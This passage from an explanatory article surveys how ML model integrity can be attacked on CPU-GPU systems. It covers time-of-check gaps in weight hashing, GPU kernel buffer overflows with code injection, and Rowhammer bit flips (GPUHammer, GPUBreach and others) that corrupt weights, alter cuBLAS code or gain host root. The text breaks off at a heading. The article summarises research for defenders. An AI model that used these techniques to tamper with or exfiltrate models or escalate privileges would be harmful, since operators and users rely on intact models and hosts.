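# How splitting machine learning models across CPUs and GPUs creates security gaps

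## How a model runs on a CPU and a GPU

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then normally stay fixed during inference, when the network answers requests. A machine that runs inference usually contains two kinds of processor. The central processing unit (CPU) runs the operating system and ordinary programs, which includes opening files, receiving requests over the network and deciding which job to run next. The graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for drawing images, applies the same arithmetic to thousands of numbers at once, which is most of the work of running a neural network.

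The CPU and GPU often have separate memories, and each has its own software and its own rules about which programs may access what. Most security tools were developed for the CPU. They scan files, check program signatures and monitor the operating system, and all of them can miss a change in the GPU's memory. Tampering here means any unauthorised change to a deployed model's weights, code, settings or data. To detect it, a defender has to know where each of these is at a given moment, which processor can alter it, and which software could detect the change.

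Much of the vocabulary comes from CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. The *Programming Model* chapter of NVIDIA's CUDA manual calls the CPU and its memory the host, and a GPU and its memory the device. In common use, "host" also includes the operating system and the programs that run on the CPU. Every CUDA program starts on the host, and host code then sends work to the GPU.

### One request, from disk to reply

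When a chatbot runs on a server with a single GPU on an expansion card, its weights start as a file on disk, perhaps tens of gigabytes long. A program on the host reads the file into main memory. It then uses the driver, the software through which the operating system controls the GPU, to copy the weights into the GPU's own memory, called device memory. There may now be three copies of the weights, but only the one in device memory affects the chatbot's output. Deleting the file would have no effect on the output until the program restarts and has to load the weights again.

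Any host program with write access can alter the weights file, and the loading program or the operating system can alter the copy in main memory. The driver can access the copy in device memory, as can the host program that allocated that memory through the driver and any GPU code that program runs. This copy is the hardest to inspect because a host tool normally has to go through the driver to read it, while a file scanner can check the disk and a privileged tool can read main memory.

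Some servers load a model without putting it in main memory. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) gives the example of GPUDirect, a family of NVIDIA techniques that can move a model from storage to GPU memory without passing through the CPU. A check that looks for the weights in main memory then won't find them.

The GPU also needs code, in the form of programs called GPU kernels, which are unrelated to an operating system's kernel. A language model needs many of them for tasks such as multiplying matrices and rescaling intermediate results. The host stores them in its program libraries. According to NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform*, a library keeps its GPU code in a container that can hold machine code for several GPU models, along with an intermediate form named PTX. The CUDA runtime, a layer of software between the program and the driver, picks the version that best suits the machine's GPU. If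 none of the machine code is compatible, the driver compiles the PTX at that point and caches the result for reuse. The cache is in the user's home directory by default.

The code that runs on the GPU may come from the library, from the cache or from a compiler that ran a second earlier, before it is loaded into device memory. On NVIDIA's newer GPUs, the driver can also modify finished machine code that the publisher built for a related chip. By default, it waits to modify each GPU kernel until that kernel first runs. The instructions on the GPU may therefore match no file that the publisher signed, even on a machine that nobody has tampered with, so a defender cannot treat every mismatch as an attack.

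When a user sends a question, the host's tokenizer splits the text into numbered pieces called tokens, and the host copies the numbers to device memory. The host then issues kernel launches, which are requests that the GPU run a given GPU kernel with given settings. The settings determine how many threads (parallel strands of execution) start and how they are divided into blocks. Each thread commonly uses its position in this arrangement to select the data it processes, so with the wrong settings, correct code can process the wrong part of a matrix or skip some of it.

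Launch settings stay in host memory, where host code can change them, until the driver submits the command. Unlike the weights, they leave no lasting copy, so a tool has to capture them at launch. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the runtime does not check at this point whether the GPU kernel it sends is the one the programmer intended. A tool that traces the CPU's path through its own program would also miss a swapped kernel, because the CPU only copies GPU code as data and never executes it.

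The GPU's threads then read weights and intermediate results from device memory and compute with them while the host does other work. Host software can detect that a job has finished and measure how long it took, but it cannot observe the steps inside the job unless someone has added monitoring code.

Even a snapshot of device memory may not show which instructions a GPU is running, because the GPU keeps recent instructions in a small, fast cache. Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs*, overwrote the code of a running program in the device memory of an older NVIDIA GPU. The program's behaviour changed when its main loop was too large for the cache, but when the loop was small, the GPU kept running the old instructions. That GPU is long out of date, and the result may not hold for current ones.

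Finally, the result goes back to main memory, and the host turns the tokens into text and sends the reply. A language model usually produces one token at a time, so the launches and the arithmetic repeat until the reply is complete. Whoever controls the host can change the reply at this last stage, even if the GPU's computation was correct.

### Page tables, direct memory access and the IOMMU

Each program refers to memory by virtual addresses. The operating system keeps page tables that map each page, a small block of virtual addresses, to a physical address in the memory chips. The tables also record permissions, such as whether the program may write to a page or execute code from it. The CPU's hardware checks the tables at each access and blocks anything they do not allow, which lets the operating system keep one program out of another's memory.

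A GPU has its own page tables. Zhu and colleagues found that these are generally accessible only through the GPU driver and invisible to the host's operating system, so a tool that inspects the operating system's page tables cannot show who can write to the weights on the GPU. GPU memory permissions also differ from the CPU's. NVIDIA's device memory, for example, lacks a separate permission for executing code.

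CUDA's "unified memory" is different from its single virtual address space. NVIDIA describes the address space as covering the whole machine, with a separate range for the CPU and each GPU, so that an address alone shows which memory it belongs to. The address space only numbers memory and does not grant access to it. Unified memory is a separate feature that lets a program allocate memory that both the CPU and GPU can use, while the runtime or the hardware moves the data to where it is needed. People also use the term for chips on which the CPU and GPU share the same physical memory.

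The GPU card usually copies data between main memory and device memory itself, instead of having the CPU copy each byte. This is called direct memory access (DMA). *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, a manual for Linux driver developers by Miller, Henderson and Jelinek, explains that a device cannot use a program's virtual addresses because DMA does not go through the CPU's virtual memory system. The device uses "bus addresses", which on simple machines are the same as physical addresses.

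That detour weakens security because the CPU checks each of its own memory accesses but not the GPU's. On the systems that Zhu and colleagues describe, the driver checks in software whether the GPU may use a region of main memory when it sets up the mapping, and the CPU does not check the GPU's later accesses. The Linux kernel's *VFIO* documentation describes a device's ability to read and write system memory as the greatest risk to overall system integrity.

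The usual remedy is an IOMMU, hardware that sits between devices and main memory and limits which parts of that memory each device can read or write. The operating system maintains the IOMMU's page tables, which are separate from the CPU's and the GPU's. *GPUBreach* (2026), a paper on attacks that start from a corrupted GPU, reports that such a GPU can reach all of main memory unless an IOMMU restricts it to the memory that the driver has assigned to it. That memory still includes buffers the driver relies on.

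An IOMMU has other limits. Some machines run without one, and Linux has a mode for this, with "unsafe" in the setting's name. Certain devices can pass data to each other without going through the IOMMU, so Linux isolates them only as a group. The hardware also caches old permissions until software clears them, and Zhu and colleagues exploited that delay to bypass the protection. Most importantly, an IOMMU protects main memory but does not control what happens inside device memory, where the weights are.

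### Three ways to arrange the memory

The chatbot's server has a discrete GPU, which sits on its own card with its own memory and exchanges data with the host over a link such as PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) lists a version of NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre GPU, with 80 gigabytes of memory. With a discrete GPU, a defender has to account for at least two copies of the weights and the transfer between them.

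Phones, most laptops and many small embedded computers instead have an integrated GPU, on the same chip or in the same package as the CPU. Both processors use the same memory chips, so they can share one copy of the weights. A host program with the right permissions can read the same bytes that the GPU uses, which makes the weights easier to check, but a program that gains those permissions improperly can overwrite the weights directly. The processors still have separate page tables, so a program on one side cannot necessarily reach everything on the other side. NVIDIA's Grace Hopper falls between the two designs. Its CPU and GPU have their own memories, but a fast link lets each use the other's, and the hardware keeps the contents consistent.

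Large models need a server with several GPUs, or several such servers. Each GPU holds part of the weights in its own memory, and the GPUs can exchange intermediate results directly while the host coordinates. No single memory contains the whole model, so a check of the model has to cover each part, the links between the parts, and the host's record of which GPU holds each part.

Servers of this size often have more than one customer, or tenant. A provider can give each tenant a whole GPU or divide a GPU among several. Wang and Oswald note that one NVIDIA method of dividing a GPU, Multi-Process Service, does not isolate the tenants' addresses from each other, so it does not suit tenants who distrust one another. They note that another method, Multi-Instance GPU, gives each tenant dedicated compute units, memory and cache.

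Two tenants on one server can still share hardware when each has its own GPU, because their traffic to main memory can pass through the same memory controller. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes how a tenant with no special privileges can time its own memory accesses to infer something about its neighbour's activity. This leaks information but does not let the tenant change the neighbour's model.

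Many phones and laptops also carry neural processing units (NPUs), and Google builds tensor processing units (TPUs) for its data centres. These accelerators need their own drivers and their own compilers, which translate a model into instructions for the chip. A request goes through much the same steps, but the compiled code differs and a monitoring tool written for CUDA will not work. Outsiders often cannot inspect the drivers. Wang and Oswald list AMD and Intel among the vendors with open-source GPU drivers for some platforms, and NVIDIA, Arm and Qualcomm among those whose drivers are typically proprietary, which leaves researchers to work out by experiment how the hardware operates.

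### What an attacker can change, and from where

An attacker can tamper with four things involved in handling a request. Changing the weights changes what the network has learned, while changing the GPU code changes the arithmetic, even if the weights are intact. Changing the launch settings leaves the weights and code intact but affects how much work runs, on which data, and even which GPU kernel runs. An attacker can also tamper with data in transit, such as the user's question, the reply, intermediate results moving between GPUs, or weights being copied to device memory.

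Lindenmeier and colleagues give an example of an attack in which every file would pass inspection, because the attacker alters no code or weights. A robot's host program chooses among several vision models according to the situation, and each model has its own GPU code. The attacker makes the program launch another model in place of the intended obstacle detector. The substitute is a genuine part of the same software package, but it has another task and outputs "no obstacle" for most inputs. To detect the swap, a defender needs a record of which GPU kernel belongs at which point in the host program.

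How much of this an attacker can do depends on their access to the machine. Someone who can only send malicious input, such as a question to a chatbot or a doctored scene in front of a camera, has no direct access to memory. They need a bug in the host program or in a GPU kernel, such as one that writes more data than its buffer can hold. Another tenant can run their own code on the machine, but has to find a flaw in the hardware or drivers that are supposed to keep tenants apart, or exploit a side effect of sharing. The machine's operator, or an intruder who has gained the operator's privileges, controls the operating system and the driver, and can replace files, read and write most memory, and falsify the reports of any monitoring tool on the host. Insiders can be attackers too. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, who sabotaged the firm's internal models.

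A defence against one of these attackers may be useless against another. Lindenmeier and colleagues built WarpGuard to check execution on both processors, and they assume that the operating system, the driver and the CUDA runtime are trustworthy. That is reasonable for a robot that attackers reach through its sensors, but it rules out a hostile operator. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) assumes nearly the reverse. The cloud operator may control the host, the storage and the network, so the protection relies on a feature of Intel processors that isolates a virtual machine from the rest of the computer. The whole model also runs on the CPU, so the results provide little evidence about models whose weights are in GPU memory.

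### What a correct hash of the model file establishes

The most common check on a model is a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short digest of fixed length, and finding a second file with the same digest is practically impossible. The publisher signs the digest, and before loading the model, a program on the host recomputes the digest and compares the two. A match establishes that the bytes this program read were the publisher's at the time it read them. Establishing that the GPU is using those same bytes takes several more steps, any of which can fail.

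Timing is the most familiar problem. If the program checks the file and then reopens it to load it, someone can replace the file in between. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use gap. Li and colleagues close it on the CPU by loading the model from the same bytes they verified, so later changes to the file don't affect what is loaded.

Using a GPU creates another gap between checking a model's weights and running the model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes how an attacker with access to GPU memory, or to the link between the processors, could change the weights after the CPU has verified them and before the GPU starts work. The weights can also change later, at any point in the weeks that a server may run without a restart. Repeated checks would help, but they are slow. Spoczynski and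 Melara estimate that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on a CPU takes several minutes, and Gan and Ghodsi report up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion weights and is tiny by current standards. Operators are therefore tempted to store the result of one check and reuse it, even though it is no longer valid once anyone alters the weights.

A defender also can't simply hash the contents of device memory and compare the result with the file's hash. The file is a single sequence of bytes, but the weights are scattered in blocks across device memory, and the loading program may convert them to another number format or divide them among several GPUs. Sentry, a system by Gan and Ghodsi, handles the scattering by computing digests on the GPU, either for the whole model or for each layer, and the publisher signs digests computed the same way. For models, Sentry ran up to 269 times faster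 than their CPU baseline, which makes it realistic to check a model every time it is loaded.

Sentry's guarantee covers tampering before the weights reach device memory, and it assumes that the machine doing the check is secure. The guarantee depends heavily on that assumption because the hashing routine is a GPU kernel that the host launches. An attacker with the operator's powers could launch something else or supply an old digest.

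Spoczynski and Melara also hash on the GPU, and argue that keeping the check and the computation on one processor removes the gap. Their sample code supports this less clearly. It reads the model file into host memory and passes that buffer to the hashing routine, but that step doesn't tie the hashed copy to the one that inference will use. Their table of capabilities lists tamper-proof verification as something for future hardware, which would extend the protection of an Intel virtual machine to the GPU.

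Matching weights do not guarantee that the rest of the model is unchanged. Li and colleagues include the tokenizer, the numerical precision and the rules for choosing each token in the computation that the owner approves, since a different tokenizer can turn the same text into different tokens. They give the example of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a general model. It changes the model's weights by ΔW = (α/r)·BA, where B and A are the trained matrices, r is their rank (a measure of the adapter's size) and α is a scaling factor from the settings. If someone sets α to zero, the adapter has no effect, but its matrices still have the correct hash.

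## Memory errors inside GPU programs

A hash check at load time does not protect the weights if the model's own GPU code overwrites them later. This can happen by mistake when a program copies more input into a buffer (memory reserved for that input) than it can hold, and the extra data overwrites whatever is stored after it. Attackers have exploited such buffer overflows in CPU programs for decades, because a carefully built input can give them control of the program. CUDA extends C and C++, which leave size checks to the programmer, so GPU kernels can contain the same bug.

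Park, Kwon and colleagues (2021) argued in *Mind control attack* that security research had largely neglected device memory as a way to attack neural networks. By manipulating this memory, they reduced predictions to random guessing in the neural network frameworks TensorFlow, CNTK and Caffe. They used GPUs from two older generations, on which researchers believed an overflow could not easily redirect a running program.

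Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024) found in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* that newer NVIDIA GPUs do not have even that obstacle. If a GPU kernel contains a suitable bug, a remote user can change a model's weights just by sending requests. The weights stay in device memory between requests, so later users get answers from the damaged model.

### Why an overflow does more damage on a GPU

When one function calls another, the processor has to save the address where the first function will resume. Programs often store this return address on the stack, an area of memory that also holds a function's temporary variables. An attacker who overflows one of those variables can overwrite the return address and so choose where the processor continues. Guo and colleagues found that NVIDIA GPUs sometimes keep return addresses on the stack, although earlier studies had concluded that they keep them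 elsewhere. Where possible, the compiler leaves the address in a register, a small store inside the processor. It moves the address to the stack when, for example, a function calls itself or has too many variables for the registers.

Each GPU thread has its own stack, stored in what CUDA calls local memory. Despite the name, this is part of device memory, as is the global memory that holds the weights. Guo and colleagues found that each piece of a thread's local memory has two virtual addresses, and that the hardware keeps it private, as CUDA intends, through only one of them. Through the other, any thread in the program can read or change another thread's stack, and an overflow that starts in global memory can do the same. The layout is predictable because the GPU interleaves the stacks of 32 threads in a fixed pattern. The researchers inferred this by reverse engineering and say some details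 may be wrong, but their experiments did produce overflows from one kind of memory into another.

Overflows can also be silent, because a stray access can pass directly from one valid buffer in global memory into the next without touching the unmapped memory that would cause an error (Singh, Lee and colleagues, *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench*, 2026).

On most CPUs, an attacker who redirects a program cannot run data that they sent to it, because the system lets a memory page be writable or executable but not both. NVIDIA GPUs have no execute permission for memory pages, so when Guo and colleagues redirected GPU programs into global memory and into a thread's stack, the GPU ran the data there as instructions. NVIDIA's page tables include a read-only bit, but the driver left it unset even on pages that held code. Anyone who can write to device memory can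 therefore add code or alter the code already there. The damage may also extend beyond the GPU. *GHost in the Shell*, by Roh, Choi and colleagues, describes attacks that start on the GPU and compromise the host on systems where Linux lets GPU kernels use host memory directly.

### What the attack did to accuracy

Guo and colleagues confirmed the memory weaknesses on five GPUs from four generations: the Tesla V100, RTX 2070, RTX 3080, A100 and RTX 4090. The list does not include the H100 or any later data-centre GPU, so some of the findings may not apply to them.

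The team then attacked four image classifiers on an A100, in a virtual machine that used the GPU through NVIDIA's vGPU software, a common arrangement in clouds. They changed weights only in each network's first layer, using two methods. With code injection, the attacker supplies new code and can choose the value it writes. The researchers chose a large number, since most weights are small. With return-oriented programming, the attacker strings together fragments of code already in device memory. In this experiment, that method gave the attacker no control over the value written. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

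| Network and test set | Before the attack | 10% of first-layer weights changed, chosen value | All first-layer weights changed, chosen value | All first-layer weights changed, value not chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.37 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.83 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 83.56 | 13.46 | 9.66 | 10.00 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | 84.97 | 58.21 | 44.35 | 65.33 |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet-1K | 93.64 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 88.54 |

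Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and 0.1% on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand. Three of the four networks fell to roughly those levels after the attacker changed a tenth of one layer to a chosen value. Guo and colleagues describe accuracy under the second method as largely unaffected, because the value it wrote happened to be small, like an ordinary weight. That description fits most of the partial changes, but both CIFAR-10 networks still dropped to chance level once the whole layer had changed.

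They also tested three sizes of Flan-T5, a family of small language models, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Code injection again reduced the models to guessing, which scores about 25% with four options per question. The second method lowered the largest model's score from 42.0% to 35.0% and the smallest model's from 29.5% to 28.2%. The smallest model had started only 4.5 points above the guessing level, so its score had less room to fall.

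All these experiments measured a general loss of accuracy, which an operator could notice by regularly testing the model on a few questions with known answers. An attacker who can choose the values could in principle cause errors that are harder to notice, such as errors on only one kind of input, but the paper did not test this.

### What the attacker needed

The attacker in this study is an ordinary remote user with no account on the machine. They need to know how the victim's weights are laid out in memory and where the code they want to run is. The code's address was easy to learn because vGPU does not support address randomisation, so addresses stayed the same between runs.

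Above all, attackers need an overflow in a GPU kernel that processes their input. Guo and colleagues did not find one in any real framework, so they added a matrix-vector multiplication function without a size check and assumed that the service used it to prepare users' images, whatever their size. The experiments therefore measure what an attacker can do with such a bug, but not how common such bugs are.

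The researchers reported the weaknesses to NVIDIA in October 2023. The company acknowledged the work and asked to be notified when the results became public. A driver from March 2024 that the researchers tested still had the same weaknesses.

### Protections on the CPU and the GPU

In *cuCatch*, a 2023 paper on a debugging tool, NVIDIA researchers wrote that CUDA has "fewer guardrails than CPU platforms" and that repeated attacks had forced CPU platforms to improve. In *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (2025), Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert examined the guardrails CUDA does have on an NVIDIA Quadro T400, with a newer driver than Guo and colleagues had used. The table combines their findings with those of Guo and colleagues.

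| Protection | Modern CPU | NVIDIA GPUs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Execute permission, which stops data from running as code | Present | Absent |
| Write protection for code | Present | Partial: the read-only bit works, but the driver does not set it |
| Address randomisation, which makes code and data harder to locate | Present | Partial: weak, and absent under vGPU |
| Stack checks, which detect an overflow before a function returns | Present in most compiled software | Partial: a compiler option, with gaps |
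| Control-flow enforcement, which restricts where returns and jumps can go | Available on recent processors if the software uses it | Absent |

A stack check places a secret value, called a canary, between a function's buffers and its return address. An overflow that reaches the return address usually destroys the canary first. Guo and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA had not adopted canaries, but Roels and colleagues found that NVIDIA's compiler offers them as an option. The compiler leaves canaries out of functions that have only small buffers, and the researchers used one such function to redirect a program. When a check fails, the GPU kernel stops, but the host program goes on to launch the next kernel with the same canary, which gives an attacker repeated chances to guess it. Roels and colleagues recommend a new canary for each launch.

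Guo and colleagues reported that one NVIDIA library, present in every CUDA program, loads at a fixed address, but Roels and colleagues found that its address changes. The difference in drivers may explain the conflicting results. Roels and colleagues still consider this randomisation weak, because all the code moves by the same amount and that amount changes only when the program restarts.

Roels and colleagues assumed in their attack that the GPU enforced execute permissions, and they succeeded anyway by reusing code from NVIDIA's runtime library. Adding these permissions would stop an attacker from running code that they had sent, but not from reusing existing code. To prevent code reuse, the researchers suggest control-flow enforcement and protected return addresses, which were developed for CPUs and still need to be evaluated on GPUs.

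### How likely such a bug is in practice

One objection is that production libraries are mature, and few of them would let a user's input reach such a bug. Guo and colleagues had to plant the bug they exploited, which supports this. They also found that NVIDIA's heavily optimised libraries for matrix arithmetic and neural networks, cuBLAS and cuDNN, almost never put return addresses on the stack, so an overflow there would usually have no return address to overwrite.

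But these bugs have been found elsewhere. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 13 buffer overflows in seven of 175 commonly used GPU programs. They also mention a 2022 overflow in Chrome's transfer of data between CPU and GPU memory, which let a malicious web page escape the browser's sandbox.

The best evidence on commercial libraries comes from an NVIDIA paper, *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, 2026). It describes a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program many altered inputs and watches for errors. The fuzzer found 43 unknown bugs in tests of 14 CUDA programs, 19 of them in commercial libraries. Six of the 19 were GPU writes outside the proper buffer, in nvTIFF, nvJPEG and nvJPEG2000, which all process image files. The fuzzer ran whole programs, including the host's checks on the input, so an input file can trigger these bugs. It found a race condition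 and two reads of uninitialised memory in cuDNN, but no out-of-bounds writes, and it reported no bugs in cuBLAS. Developers have fixed 40 of the 43 bugs.

The objection is therefore reasonable for a text chatbot, whose input reaches the GPU as token numbers and goes mostly through matrix arithmetic. It is much weaker for a service that decodes its users' images on the GPU. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis report bugs, not working attacks, and controlling an invalid write is much harder than finding one. But image buffers and weights are both in global memory, so an attacker who could control where such a write lands might corrupt the weights without redirecting the program's execution.

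### Bounds checking and other defences

The most direct remedy is to check that each memory access stays within its buffer. Developers can already test their programs with memcheck, part of NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer. But when Singh and colleagues wrote small CUDA programs that each contained one deliberate memory error, memcheck detected only 18 of the 144 that it should have covered. The results were the same on an RTX A5000, an A100 and a GH200. Memcheck missed all 24 tests in which an access went past one buffer on a thread's stack into another, the kind of bug that Guo and colleagues planted.

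NVIDIA's *Better Bug Detection* explains that Memcheck checks whether an address belongs to any allocated memory, so it misses an overflow from one live buffer into its neighbour. CUDA 13.1 added a compiler option that catches these overflows by making each pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) carry the limits of its own buffer. The option finds a bug only if the test run triggers it, and it requires recompiling the code, which a customer cannot do with a closed-source library. NVIDIA also warns that the resulting code is for debugging and "not fit for deployment".

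Checks that stay on while a model serves users must add little delay and use little memory. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *CuSafe* that their tool slowed programs by an average of 13% and used 0.3% more memory on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs, in benchmarks that included the language models LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They found that CuSafe covered more kinds of error than competing tools, but they measured this on only 33 programs, a collection that Singh and colleagues describe as limited in size and scope.

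New hardware could reduce the slowdown further. *GPUArmor*, a 2026 design from NVIDIA researchers, combines compiler analysis with small additions to the GPU. It slows programs by 8% on average, compared with nearly 36% for cuCatch, and a variant that needs no recompiling slows them by 2.2%. Customers cannot add GPUArmor to GPUs they already own. Bounds checks of any kind also do not protect against faults in the memory chips themselves, such as the bit flips caused by Rowhammer.

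Write protection for code could come sooner than execute permission, because NVIDIA could introduce it through a driver update. When Guo and colleagues set a page's read-only bit by hand while a program was running, the GPU blocked changes to that page. The driver would have to set the bit after it finishes preparing each GPU kernel. Execute permission is harder to add because the page-table format has no bit for it. Until GPUs have one, an operator can try to detect a redirected program as it runs by tracing execution on both the CPU and the GPU, as WarpGuard does.

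## Rowhammer in GPU memory

Rowhammer is a fault in memory chips that lets a program change data without writing to it. A program that accesses one row of memory cells often enough can change bits in neighbouring rows, including rows that hold another user's data. Page tables and bounds checks don't block these accesses because each one is legitimate.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published five Rowhammer attacks on NVIDIA cards that have their own memory. The first attack corrupted a neural network's weights. Later ones took over the whole machine, and the most recent did so with error correction turned on. Where the CPU and GPU share memory chips, code on the CPU can also cause Rowhammer faults.

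### How reading one row changes another

Main memory and GPU memory both consist of DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The cells lie in rows, which are grouped into banks. To read anything in a row, the chip must activate the whole row, and each activation makes the cells in nearby rows lose charge a little faster. If a cell loses enough charge, its bit flips.

DRAM cells leak charge even when undisturbed, so the memory regularly refreshes every row to restore it. For GDDR6, the memory on many gaming and workstation cards, the standard allows at most 32 milliseconds between refreshes of a row. An attacker has to fit all the activations needed to flip a bit into that interval. On an RTX A6000, an NVIDIA workstation card, *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports an interval of about 23 milliseconds and a minimum of 12,300 activations of one row to flip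 a bit. Flipping a bit takes fewer activations as manufacturers pack cells more densely. The paper cites 139,000 for DDR3, an older type of main memory, and 10,000 for its successor, DDR4.

Ordinary refresh is therefore too slow, so manufacturers have added target row refresh. A circuit in the chip checks for rows with unusually many activations and refreshes their neighbours early. The circuit can track only a limited number of rows at once, and all five attacks bypassed it.

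Error-correcting code (ECC) repairs a bit flip after it happens. On NVIDIA's workstation cards, the memory stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. That is enough to correct one wrong bit in the block and to detect two, but the code can fail if three are wrong. Cards with GDDR6 normally ship with ECC off because it takes up memory and slows the card down.

### One flipped bit in a 16-bit weight

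Many networks store their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, a format known as FP16. Each number has one sign bit *s*, five exponent bits that encode a whole number *e*, and ten fraction bits that encode a whole number *f*. Its value is normally

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024).

A weight of 0.046875 equals 1.5 × 2^−5, so *s* is 0, *e* is 10 (01010 in binary) and *f* is 512. If the first exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, *e* becomes 26 (11010), and the weight becomes 1.5 × 2^11, or 3,072. The flip adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. A flip in the last fraction bit would change the original weight by about 0.00003.

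A network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. A weight of 3,072 among thousands of small ones can dominate the sum whatever the input, and the next layer receives the distorted result. Most weights are vulnerable to this kind of damage because the first exponent bit is 0 in every FP16 number between −2 and 2. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which almost half of a network's weights could each cause serious harm if a single bit flipped.

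### GPUHammer: damage to a neighbour's weights

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar tested three GPUs with ECC off: the A6000, a laptop RTX 3080 with GDDR6, and an A100, a data-centre card with stacked memory called HBM2e. They attacked four banks on each card for 30 hours per bank. The A6000 produced eight bit flips, with at least one in each attacked bank, and the other two cards produced none.

Eight bit flips were enough for Lin and colleagues to attack image classifiers on an A6000 GPU. Two users take turns on the GPU, and their data can lie in the same memory bank. The attacker can run ordinary GPU programs but has no special privileges. The victim runs one of five well-known image classifiers with FP16 weights, and both users rely on a memory manager that immediately reuses any memory a program frees. Lin and colleagues did not try the attack with CUDA's standard allocator, which waits longer before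 reusing memory.

The researchers tried four of the eight flips on each classifier. Two landed on the first exponent bit of a weight, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, the level of random guessing. The other two landed on fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per flip, each on a different weight, but with one of the harmful flips, the classifiers lost on average more than 99% of their accuracy within eight attempts. Classifiers with 32-bit weights lost almost no accuracy because none of the flips landed on the first exponent bit in that format.

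The researchers reported the problem to NVIDIA in January 2025, and the company confirmed it. All eight bit flips were isolated single-bit errors, which ECC would have corrected.

### GPUBreach: page tables and GPU code

A GPU keeps its page tables in device memory, so Rowhammer can flip bits in them too. One flipped bit can change which page an entry points to. If the new page holds another page table, the attacker can edit their own mappings and then read or write anything in device memory. Three teams presented such attacks at the same conference in 2026.

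The attack in *GPUBreach*, a paper from the same University of Toronto group as GPUHammer, started from an ordinary user's program on an A6000 with ECC off. It also needs CUDA's unified memory feature, so it does not work on the virtual-GPU set-ups that turn that feature off.

The researchers changed a single branch instruction in the GPU's copy of cuBLAS and left the victim's weights unchanged. Accuracy fell to about 0.1% in all five classifiers that GPUHammer had attacked, because they all use the library, while running times changed by less than 7%. The attacker had to know the victim's versions of PyTorch and cuBLAS and find the right instruction in advance. The library had 5,436 candidate branches. A thousand random changes produced nothing useful, but a systematic search took less than two hours.

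Re-hashing the weights while the model runs would not reveal this change, and neither would hashing the library file on disk, so *GPUBreach* calls the attack stealthy. But it is stealthy only against checks on files and weights. Any test with known answers would expose a classifier that is right one time in a thousand.

The same access lets an attacker steal data. The team copied the weights of a running language model and recovered the private key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges run with cuPQC, an NVIDIA encryption library.

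### From device memory to the host

An entry in the GPU's page tables also records whether a page is in device memory or the host's main memory. An attacker who can edit these entries can therefore direct the GPU's memory transfers (DMA) to main memory. If the IOMMU is off, nothing limits which parts of it those transfers can reach.

*GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) used this route on an A6000 to read and write all of the host's memory. *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) reports over 1,100 flips on a GeForce RTX 3060, a common desktop card, and shows that one suitable flip could lead to root, the highest level of privilege on a Linux system. Both attacks need the IOMMU and ECC to be off, which is a common configuration. The security writer Bruce Schneier notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that BIOS settings leave the IOMMU off by default.

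Press reports made the findings look broader than they were. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* said that researchers had tested 25 GDDR6 cards and found most of them vulnerable. Hu and colleagues did test 25 cards from two GPU generations, but their abstract claims only that nearly all the RTX A6000s were vulnerable. The article also offered the IOMMU as a remedy, but the IOMMU does not block GPUBreach, though it does block GDDRHammer and GeForge.

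Even with the IOMMU on, a GPU can write to the buffers that hold its messages to the driver. GPUBreach identifies dozens of places where NVIDIA's driver uses values from the GPU without checking them. Its attack falsifies one message to make the driver write past the end of a buffer in the operating system's kernel, then uses that overflow to gain root. The host's driver therefore has the same kind of bug that threatens GPU kernels, and Rowhammer gives an attacker a way to trigger it.

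The Hacker News' *New GPUBreach Attack Enables Full CPU* (2026) described GPUBreach as the first demonstration that bit flips in GPU memory can compromise a whole system. GDDRHammer and GeForge, which came out at about the same time, can also do this, but of the three, only GPUBreach works with the IOMMU enabled.

The driver's weakness does not depend on the card. *GPUBreach* reports that this stage worked across driver versions 545 to 580, and also on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card when the researchers simulated the flips. The attacker still needs another leak to learn where the operating system's kernel keeps its data. The researchers told NVIDIA in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its Rowhammer security notice. Google, which rents out GPUs, paid a $600 reward. The researchers suggest that the driver copy each message to a private buffer and check every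 value before using it.

For a defender, the attacker's move from the GPU to root matters more than any loss of accuracy. Someone with root can stop a monitoring tool on the host, edit its records or replace the driver it uses to read device memory. WarpGuard and Sentry both assume a trustworthy host. GPUBreach breaks that assumption, and the attacker needs only permission to run programs on the GPU to begin. Records that the host sent to another machine before the attack are still usable, but anything it reports afterwards may be false.

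### GPUThor: an attack with ECC on

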